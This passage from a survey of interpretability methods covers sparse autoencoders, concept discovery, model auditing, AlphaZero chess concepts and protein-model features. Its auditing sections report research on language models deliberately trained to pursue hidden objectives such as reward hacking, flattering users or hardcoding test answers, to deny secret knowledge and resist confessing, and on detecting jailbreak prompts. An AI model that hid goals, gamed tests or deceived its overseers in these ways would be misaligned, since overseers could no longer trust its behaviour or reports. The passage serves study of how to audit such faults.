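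An informative certificate is also a modest achievement, since layer 20 can get one even though the model with the SAE agreed with the original on only 36% of next tokens. The bound is loose too, because it counts the harm done by the SAE twice, once in the SAE's own loss and again in the difference. At layer 30, for example, the limit of 7.17 is roughly 6.21 plus a difference of 0.92 and a small allowance for missing features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say explicitly that they test only prediction, and that a certified SAE may still have features nobody can interpret.

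Average loss on ordinary text can also hide an SAE's sensitivity to rewording. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrased sentences and found that the most active features often changed even though the meaning did not. They also verified mathematically that the gap between SAE and model can be substantial for such inputs. The SAE is not responsible for all of the change in features, since the paraphrases sometimes changed the model's own prediction too.

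### Adding a penalty back to Top-k

Jacquier and colleagues trained Top-k SAEs with and without an added sparsity penalty, keeping everything else the same. They used the SAEs to explain three image models rather than language models. This comparison isolated the effect of the regulariser, whereas Yeh and colleagues did not isolate the effect of theirs.

Their first penalty applies to the amounts that Top-k discards. Amounts outside the top *k* have no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training leaves them unconstrained. The penalty adds up these amounts and pushes them towards zero, so that a feature responds strongly only where it is likely to be selected. It skips features that no image in the current batch selects, because no reconstruction error would oppose the penalty, and it would switch them off permanently.

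The second penalty is the ratio

(*a*₁ + … + *a_m*) / √(*a*₁² + … + *a_m*²),

where the *a_i* are the amounts before the selection. If one feature has an amount of 6 and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1. If four features have 3 each, it is 12/6 = 2. Its square, 1 or 4, gives the effective number of active features. Doubling every amount leaves the ratio the same, so this penalty does not reward shrinkage.

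Jacquier and colleagues measured readability with a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that most strongly activate a feature resemble one another. The table gives average scores for ImageNet photographs with *k* = 32, each followed by the share of variance the SAE explained.

| Image model | Top-k alone | With the penalty on discarded amounts | With the ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
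| CLIP | 0.498; 0.775 | 0.526; 0.774 | 0.503; 0.777 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586; 0.774 | 0.594; 0.774 | 0.586; 0.775 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346; 0.776 | 0.474; 0.780 | 0.414; 0.800 |

The first penalty raised the score in all 18 combinations of model, data set and *k*, by between about 1% and two thirds. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty to give the largest gain that kept reconstruction on a par with plain Top-k, which partly explains why reconstruction stayed steady. They also report that scores improved over a broad range of strengths.

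The features thus became more readable with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The experiment does not show whether these features are closer to the ones the image models use, because neither the monosemanticity score nor the variance explained depends on what later layers do with a feature.

### How automated descriptions fail

A set of 16,384 features is too large to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model. Usually, the model reads some texts that activate a feature and writes a description, which a judge then uses to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. Li and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, described earlier, gives reason for caution about such scores.

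The choice of fresh texts can make the score meaningless. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of texts will probably mention neither, in which case a judge who always predicts "inactive" gets a perfect score with any description.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined all 16,384 features of the Gemma-2-9B SAE mentioned above. Three language models described each feature, and each description received three automated scores. Three interpretability experts then used a visual tool to sort the features into five groups, labelling some by hand and using a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest.

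By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had a description that fitted. Most of the others (43% to 46% of all features) were noisy, meaning that the experts could find no pattern in the texts these features responded to. The experts attributed the noisy features to the SAE rather than to the language models that wrote the descriptions, so better descriptions would not fix most of the failures.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on the scores and on the similarity between features, the cut-offs misclassified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Other failures appeared only when an expert compared two features. One feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had a separate feature. Each description looked accurate on its own, but the boundary between the two features was arbitrary.

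The percentages are rough. Each expert assigned a final category by hand to only about 90 to 110 features, and the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers had compiled with the help of a language model. The experts also differed in how strictly they separated noisy features from well-explained ones. However, all three independently found noise to be the main problem. That finding is more reliable than the exact percentages, though it comes from one SAE at one layer.

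An average over features can also hide which ones matter. Suppose four features are active on a token, in amounts of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and people can read all but the first. Three quarters of the features are readable, but they account for only 40% of the total. Zhang and Wang call a feature's share of the total its dominance. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found that dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

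### Readable features and influential ones

If SAE features are the units a model computes with, changing a readable feature should change the output as its description suggests. Researchers test this by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and between about 50 and 820 active features per token. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

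The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.30. Across pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation varied with sparsity, from 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features, to 0.18 at both 160 and 320 and slightly below zero at 520 and 820. Each group had only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 was clearly different from zero. Interpretability is therefore some guide to how well an SAE steers when the SAE is very sparse, but little or no guide otherwise.

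Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by about 53% over the best earlier way of choosing features, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. In their outline of the procedure, however, they describe this second comparison as using each SAE's gain from the selection. If so, the result supports only the weaker claim that more interpretable SAEs gained no more than others.

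Part of the mismatch arises because people usually look for features that are active when a behaviour occurs, which does not show that the features cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that such a method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

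The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activations, did much better. Across four combinations of model and SAE, it correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of cases where there was any effect. A linear fit between the feature and the output was right in 17 to 35%, which is worse than chance, perhaps because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. Guo and colleagues claim only that activity is a poor way to tell which SAE features have influence, not that the features lack it.

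Steering is also less dependable than successful examples suggest. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated well-known Anthropic experiments using public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the context and how strongly the feature was added. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

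### Whether sparsity reveals structure or imposes it

The best argument that sparsity reveals structure is that SAEs are trained without labels and still find features that people can name. Nothing in the objective refers to first letters or base64, so such features would be surprising if the model did not represent them. Researchers can also steer the model with some of these features and predict the effects of removing them, which is further evidence that the model uses these directions.

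But text is itself sparse, since a given sentence is in one language and about a few topics. The French law example shows that the penalty follows such patterns in the data. Because activations carry plenty of information about the text, a feature that people recognise may reflect how texts group together without being a unit that later layers use separately.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found that neither larger nor smaller SAEs contained units that could not be divided or merged further. If sparsity uncovered the model's own units, SAEs of different sizes should at least agree on them, with a larger SAE adding what a smaller one had missed. Moving features between SAEs of different sizes showed instead that some features in the larger SAE combined several from the smaller one, much as "French law" combines a language and a topic. A second SAE, trained on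 the feature directions of the first, could also break single features down into sparse mixtures of others.

Increasing sparsity does not necessarily produce smaller units. In 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design that Zhang and Wang examined for GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs concentrated more of the total amount in a few dominant features. They ask whether a stronger penalty separates concepts or mainly suppresses minor features and loads more onto the major ones.

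Some of these distortions count against SAEs more than others. Shrinkage came from one penalty, and newer designs largely avoid it. Absorption, splitting and the loss of planes follow from rewarding short descriptions, so they can occur whether sparsity is imposed by a penalty or a hard limit. An SAE feature that passes a causal test is therefore good evidence that the model uses information along that direction, but much weaker evidence that the model represents it as a single concept. A missing feature is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the model may represent it in a form that would take too many active features to describe.

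## What the choice means for auditing a model

An auditor examining a model before release may want to test a specific suspicion, such as whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on the patient's skin colour. The auditor may also want to find out whether the model relies on anything that nobody has thought to check. Concepts that people recognise suit the first task, but they can miss features for which people have no familiar concept. A search without interpretability regularisers may account for more of the model but still leave the auditor unable to tell whether the suspected feature is involved.

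### A ruler that decides the outcome

In an invented example, a classifier scores photographs of skin lesions and flags every lesion that scores above 6.0. It gives one lesion 6.3, of which the lesion's shape contributes 4.0, its colour 1.5 and a ruler lying beside it 0.8. The classifier may have learned to treat a ruler as a warning sign because doctors measured mainly the lesions that already worried them.

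Suppose a discovery method rewards concepts that doctors recognise in lesions, and it returns only shape and colour. Together these account for 5.5 of the total score of 6.3, or 87%, and both are sensible reasons for flagging a lesion. But 5.5 is below the threshold, so the classifier flagged this lesion only because of the ruler. An auditor relying on the returned concepts would be right that the classifier uses colour, but wrong to conclude that it uses nothing improper.

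A method without regularisers might instead return two patterns that contribute 3.5 and 2.8. Together they account for the full 6.3, but each responds to a mixture of shape, colour and ruler, so the auditor cannot pick out the ruler or work out how much colour matters.

The readable explanation does less harm if it comes with a residual. The auditor then sees that 5.5 of the score comes from named concepts and 0.8 from something unnamed. The score exceeds the threshold by only 0.3, so the named concepts alone would not have reached it. If most of the photographs with the largest residuals contain a ruler, an auditor who looks through them will easily spot the cause.

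### When the auditor has a suspect

An auditor who already suspects that the model relies on the ruler may not need concept discovery. They can use TCAV to test the concept from examples they supply or, more simply, photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler and compare the model's scores.

Work on language models also favours methods that start from labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well linear probes (single directions trained on labelled examples) and classifiers built on SAE features could detect prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. They tested both on new collections of prompts, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals.

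The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts, where AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few readable features would pick up fewer accidental cues. After this and similar results elsewhere, they gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although they still use SAEs as one tool among others.

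Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on 113 detection tasks. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE classifiers. They chose an SAE classifier in 14 tasks, but average performance on fresh data fell slightly. SAEs gave no average gain when training data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

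These experiments concern detection, which is only part of an audit. A probe can show that the activations carry information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. The auditor still has to change the concept and see whether the output changes.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found features whose names would mislead an auditor. One identified Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase. A readable vocabulary therefore helps an auditor check a suspicion only if the names are accurate and still apply to the inputs the model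 will receive.

### Surprises that people can name

A concept can be unexpected and still easy to recognise. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD, the segment-based version of MCD, found human hands, which few auditors would have thought to check for.

Finding the hands shows that they recur in frog photographs and form a group in the network's activations, but not that the classifier relies on them. Grobrügge and colleagues treat the hands as a sign of a spurious correlation and recommend measuring how much such concepts affect predictions, but they do not report that measurement for the hands. An auditor would want to know how much the hands add to the frog logit, and whether a photograph of empty hands also raises it.

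Other cues may have escaped the search. HU-MCD's 14 concepts for the frog class left about a third of the squared class weights in the residual. The method also counts a group of segments as a concept only if it has more than 50 members, so a watermark that appeared once in each of 40 of the 400 frog photographs could not have become its own concept.

SAEs have exposed unexpected cues in text. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often in a space.

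Both discoveries were about the data, and a model trained on such data might or might not pick up the cue. SAEs were also not essential to either discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation cue again by running an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where the probe responded most. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found their cues without SAEs, given more time.

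At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used an SAE to investigate misbehaviour in models. One model had been through training on inaccurate health information and had started to misbehave much more widely. Another sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, the researchers collected good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 pairs for the first and 148 for the second, and estimated how much each SAE feature had contributed to the bad ones. For one feature at one token, the estimate is

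attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *ā* is its average over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes with the activations, and the loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. The attribution is therefore high if the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the attribution for the good answer from the attribution for the bad answer and averaged the differences over the pairs.

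The same feature ranked first for both kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers called it "provocative" because it responded to heated political argument and amplifying it produced incendiary text. Steering well-behaved models with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. OpenAI also reports using an SAE to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

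The shared cause was a surprise, and the steering tests support it whatever the feature is called. But the researchers already had examples of the bad behaviour. Their method looks for the cause of a known fault, so it helps less with a fault that nobody has noticed.

Auditors can't easily tell how many surprises such searches miss, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The figure may differ for real activations, but it gives auditors reason to treat a failure to find an alarming feature as weak evidence that the model has none.

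### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can score an audit if they planted the fault themselves. In a 2025 exercise, developers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the measure used to reward a model. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result does not show what SAEs contributed, because a team's success also depends on its other tools and its members' skill.

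People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies have used language models as auditors. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. SAEs helped an auditing model guess the secrets, but the best black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, helped more.

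Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the audited model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

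With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. As a group, the tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

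SAEs did make a difference in one case. The model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs added. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had led the auditor to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor could read the feature's description but did not work out what the model might be doing wrong. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating.

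The SAE tool also selected for readability. It ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then checked whether the features at each token shared a theme, and the tool discarded tokens where they did not, assuming they were noise. Some filter was necessary because the raw output was too long and noisy for the auditor to use, but this one could have hidden a behaviour whose features looked unrelated. The results do not show how much the filter contributed to the SAEs' weak performance, since the 50 prompts may not have triggered many of the behaviours.

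Faults in real models may be harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

### A detector built from describable features

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) instead used readable features to build the model that would be audited. The model detects AI-written text, a task that matters when schools or journals act on the result.

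A language model described each SAE feature and then predicted from the description how active the feature would be in 50 documents. Features were kept if the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was at least 0.7. The detector's score is a weighted sum of the remaining features, so every part of the score comes from a feature with a description.

They also trained detectors on all the features, so their results show how much worse detection gets without the unreadable ones. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector caught on one of the test sets, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The texts in this set differed from the training texts.

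| Source of the features | All features | Readable features only |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose SAE | 81.8% | 61.3% |
| SAE adapted to the detection texts | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| SAE adapted to an existing neural detector | 47.8% | 49.1% |

Dropping the unreadable features lowered the first detector's performance by about 20 percentage points but did not affect the other two. An auditor could not have predicted this from the descriptions, since all the remaining features had passed the same threshold.

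The last row is the most relevant to auditing someone else's model, because its features come from an existing detector. That detector caught 53.2% of the AI texts in this test, against 49.1% for the readable version. On a second collection, the figures were 74.9% and 64.5%. The readable version is thus a different detector, and an auditor who used it to explain the original would have to check that the two agree on individual texts and for the same reasons.

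The readable features revealed some doubtful cues. All the trained detectors separated human peer reviews from AI-written ones almost perfectly, so Dugan and colleagues suspected a shortcut. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, for an opening square bracket, was active in 22,541 reviews by a Llama model and 7 by people. Dugan and colleagues let the auditor decide whether these habits are legitimate evidence, which they might be if the models keep them in other settings.

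The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were accurate enough to act on. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the resulting change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated importance. For the readable features, the rank correlation was about 0.8 on peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 on general texts.

One reason for the gap may be that descriptions are often too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the available texts follows "Hello", the description "the name Tom" will get a perfect score, although it is wrong. In an informal check, roughly half the descriptions were almost exact and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An auditor can therefore still miss something in a detector that has no residual if the descriptions are inaccurate.

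### What an audit report could state

An audit report should first state which definition of completeness it uses. The 87% in the lesion example is a share of one photograph's score. MCD's completeness is a share of the squared class weights, while Yeh and colleagues measure the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the concepts recover. Suppose the lesion classifier is right about 90 photographs in 100, guessing would be right about 50, and the best prediction from shape and colour alone is right about 88. Completeness on the accuracy measure is then (0.88 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.95, but an auditor could not tell from this figure or the 87% that a ruler determines the classifier's answer in some cases.

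The report should also give the largest residuals and how often the residual changes the decision, because an average alone can hide large residuals. If 5 photographs in 100 contain a ruler that adds 0.8, and the residual is otherwise zero, the average residual is only 0.04. Three photographs from the invented example show the difference.

| Photograph | Named concepts | Residual | Score | Flagged | Flagged without the residual |
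|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline lesion with ruler | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 | Yes | No |
| Obvious lesion with ruler | 8.5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless lesion, no ruler | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | No | No |

The residual is the same in the first two photographs but changes the decision only in the first. A residual can also contribute zero without being empty. For example, if a ruler adds 0.8 to the score and ink marks on the skin subtract 0.8, the two cancel in any photograph that shows both. The report could therefore include how much of the activation lies in the residual, as well as what the residual contributes to the score.

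An audit should report separate results for cases with large residuals and for inputs unlike the training data. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the original activations and on an SAE's reconstructions, which leave out whatever the SAE failed to capture. Using the reconstructions lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt, so an auditor who tested only those would have judged the missing part harmless. On new kinds of prompt, the drop was 0.048, more than 25 times as large.

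Finally, the report could list the concepts that the auditor or the method dropped as unreadable, with the rule for dropping them and their effect on the output. The rule might be a minimum number of segments, a threshold for description scores or a judgement that features share no theme. If the explanation is a sum, the auditor can move the dropped concepts into the residual instead of deleting them, so that the parts still add up to the model's score. The auditor could then search the residual for structure, this time without interpretability regularisers. If one unnamed pattern decided 3% of cases, the auditor could report it with the photographs from those cases, and someone who knows the subject better might recognise what they have in common.

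## What the choice means for learning science from a model

A scientist who studies a model to learn about the world can't count on an expert to recognise an unnamed pattern, because the most valuable patterns are ones no expert has seen. For example, a search that rewards resemblance to known cell types would tend to miss the undescribed sub-class of cancer cells that Vielhaben and colleagues had in mind.

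But an unfamiliar concept only adds to science if somebody can learn or test it. Suppose a method finds a 40-dimensional subspace that helps a network predict which patients will relapse. Pathologists look at the cells where it is active, but cannot tell them from other cells or predict anything from them. A hospital could still use the network, but nobody would know more about relapse. The method therefore has to take the human learner into account at some stage, and research on a chess program shows what happens when it does so after the search for concepts.

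### Probing AlphaZero for concepts people already have

AlphaZero, developed at DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. A tree search uses the network to explore continuations before the program moves. AlphaZero trained on no human games, so any concept it shares with people must come from the game itself.

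In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such shared concepts. They wrote formulas for 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and added the components that the conventional chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position. For each concept, they trained sparse linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with one probe for each layer at each stage of AlphaZero's training.

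Many concepts became predictable from AlphaZero's activations after about 32,000 training steps. Prediction accuracy typically rose through the first 10 of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from differences in piece counts alone, the weight for each piece settled near the value chess books give it.

Like TCAV, probes are limited to the concepts that somebody supplies, and there were signs that the concepts supplied for AlphaZero were incomplete. As training went on, AlphaZero's activations predicted Stockfish's "threats" score better at first, then worse as the program grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into non-negative parts, as ICE and CRAFT do, and could not explain most of the parts from later layers. They concluded that their concepts mainly covered the earlier layers, and ended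 by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

Several of the same researchers took up that question in a second study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Their search starts from the moves AlphaZero chooses instead of a list of chess ideas.

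In any position, the tree search compares possible continuations. Let *z_t*⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the continuation that AlphaZero prefers, and *z_t*⁻ the activations after *t* moves of one that it rates lower. The search looks for the vector *v* that minimises

|*v*₁| + … + |*v_d*|, such that *v* · *z_t*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z_t*⁻ for every *t*.

The concept must be at least as present along the preferred line as along the lower-rated one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reverse this requirement. They add more lower-rated lines that branch off a move or two later, which narrows down the possible vectors. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

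Suppose the activations are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the other. The preference could reflect more of the first entry or less of the second. If the concept has to score at least 1 higher on the preferred line, both (0.5, 0) and (0, −1) qualify, and the search picks (0.5, 0) because its entries are smaller. (Some such margin is necessary, since a vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written.)

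The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty familiar from SAEs. Schut and colleagues justify it as a way to remove irrelevant information, and the formula does not refer to human chess ideas. The penalty is still an assumption, as is the use of one vector per plan. The researchers acknowledge that a plan may combine several concepts and that some concepts may not be linear.

They also chose where to search with novelty in mind. To find concepts from late in training, they used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move. They concentrated on two layers where positions from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one of the layers).

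### Teachability as a filter after the search

Many of the vectors from this search represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network:

1. Find other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the concept's inequalities. These are the concept's prototypes.
2. Take as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's best move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
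3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the rest.

In the results shown, students taught with prototypes improved far more than those taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't mean that those vectors were impossible to teach.

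The second filter tested novelty. The researchers rebuilt each remaining vector from *k* directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and again from *k* directions typical of human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

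Neither filter appears in the formula that produced the vectors. If teachability had been a penalty in that formula, the search could have moved each vector towards something easier to learn, even if it then explained AlphaZero's choices less well, much as the penalty on similar concepts increased the angle between the windows and livery directions. A filter can only accept or reject a vector. Researchers can also count the vectors a filter rejects, whereas a penalty leaves no record of the concepts it has altered.

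Filtering still biases the final list. A concept that strongly affects AlphaZero's play but is hard to transfer will be missing, so the list does not summarise how AlphaZero plays. The student was also a version of AlphaZero, with the same architecture, so passing the test is weak evidence that a person could learn the concept. The novelty score can identify directions that are unusual in human games, but a grandmaster might still find the idea familiar.

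### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, or say which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

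| Grandmaster | Correct before instruction | Correct after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, so the result for any one concept comes from a single person and about eight puzzles.

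Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Any results that fit these counts have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

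It is also uncertain what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues mention that the instruction may only have primed them to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. A control group of grandmasters taught with random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this, but the study used that control only for the student networks. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

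One of the puzzles shows why the concepts are hard to put into words. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for lesser pieces and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would have a losing position.

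Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes. They grant that it may not be clear exactly what its examples have in common. To interpret it, they fitted a graph that links it to known concepts, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Because they did this after the search, the known concepts could not affect which vector the search found. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before instruction and two of four afterwards.

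### Protein features that match no annotation

This problem is harder in biology. Researchers can test a chess move by playing on, but they may need months in a laboratory to test a claim about a protein. Biological sequences are also not readable to people, as Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*.

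A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from millions of these chains much as a text model learns from sentences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small protein model, ESM-2-8M, with roughly 10,000 features per layer. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

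In the best layer, 2,548 SAE features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 single neurons. SAEs trained on a model with shuffled weights produced no matches, so the matches depend on what the protein model had learned. But fewer than 20% of the features across layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

A later study found a similar result with a much larger set of concepts. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins and reason about their function. The paper compares the model's SAE features with more than 9,000 concepts on 100,000 proteins, and labels a feature only if it predicts a concept on unseen proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. Under this rule, 13.7% of the active features received a label and about 86% were left unmatched, while the untrained dictionary's rate was 1.1%.

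These percentages are a poor measure of how much new biology the models contain. An unmatched feature may be noise, or a fragment of a known concept that the scoring rule misses. Simon and Zou found a feature that was active on just two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It covered 1.1% of the domain's amino acids, so they instead counted whether it was active anywhere in each domain, which raised the figure to 100%. An unmatched feature can also reflect a gap in the labels. One cluster without Swiss-Prot labels detected glycosyltransferases, a known family of enzymes.

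The share of concepts that match a feature can also be much higher than the share of features that match a concept. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an SAE with 20,480 features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, or 49%. There were 2,677 matching feature-concept pairs, so at most 13% of the features matched any concept. With a smaller protein model, the best SAE matched only 95 concepts.

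To check features beyond Swiss-Prot, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each feature from 40 example proteins, much as language-model features are described automatically. A follow-up paper, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025), combined such descriptions with more than 20 annotation databases and a structural test. This test checks whether the regions where a feature is active have similar three-dimensional shapes, and it can succeed even if the shape has no name. None of these checks is a laboratory experiment, so they can show that a feature is consistent but not that it has a biological function.

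Designers can also build biological knowledge into the search itself. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses known annotations during training, which should produce more features with recognisable meanings but favours what the annotators already knew. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* instead adds a penalty that favours features with similar activity on nearby amino acids, because functional motifs often span neighbouring positions. This penalty relies on an assumption about proteins rather than about what readers will recognise, so it leaves room for unknown motifs, though it could still hide a pattern that depends on single, isolated amino acids.

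### When a name comes too early

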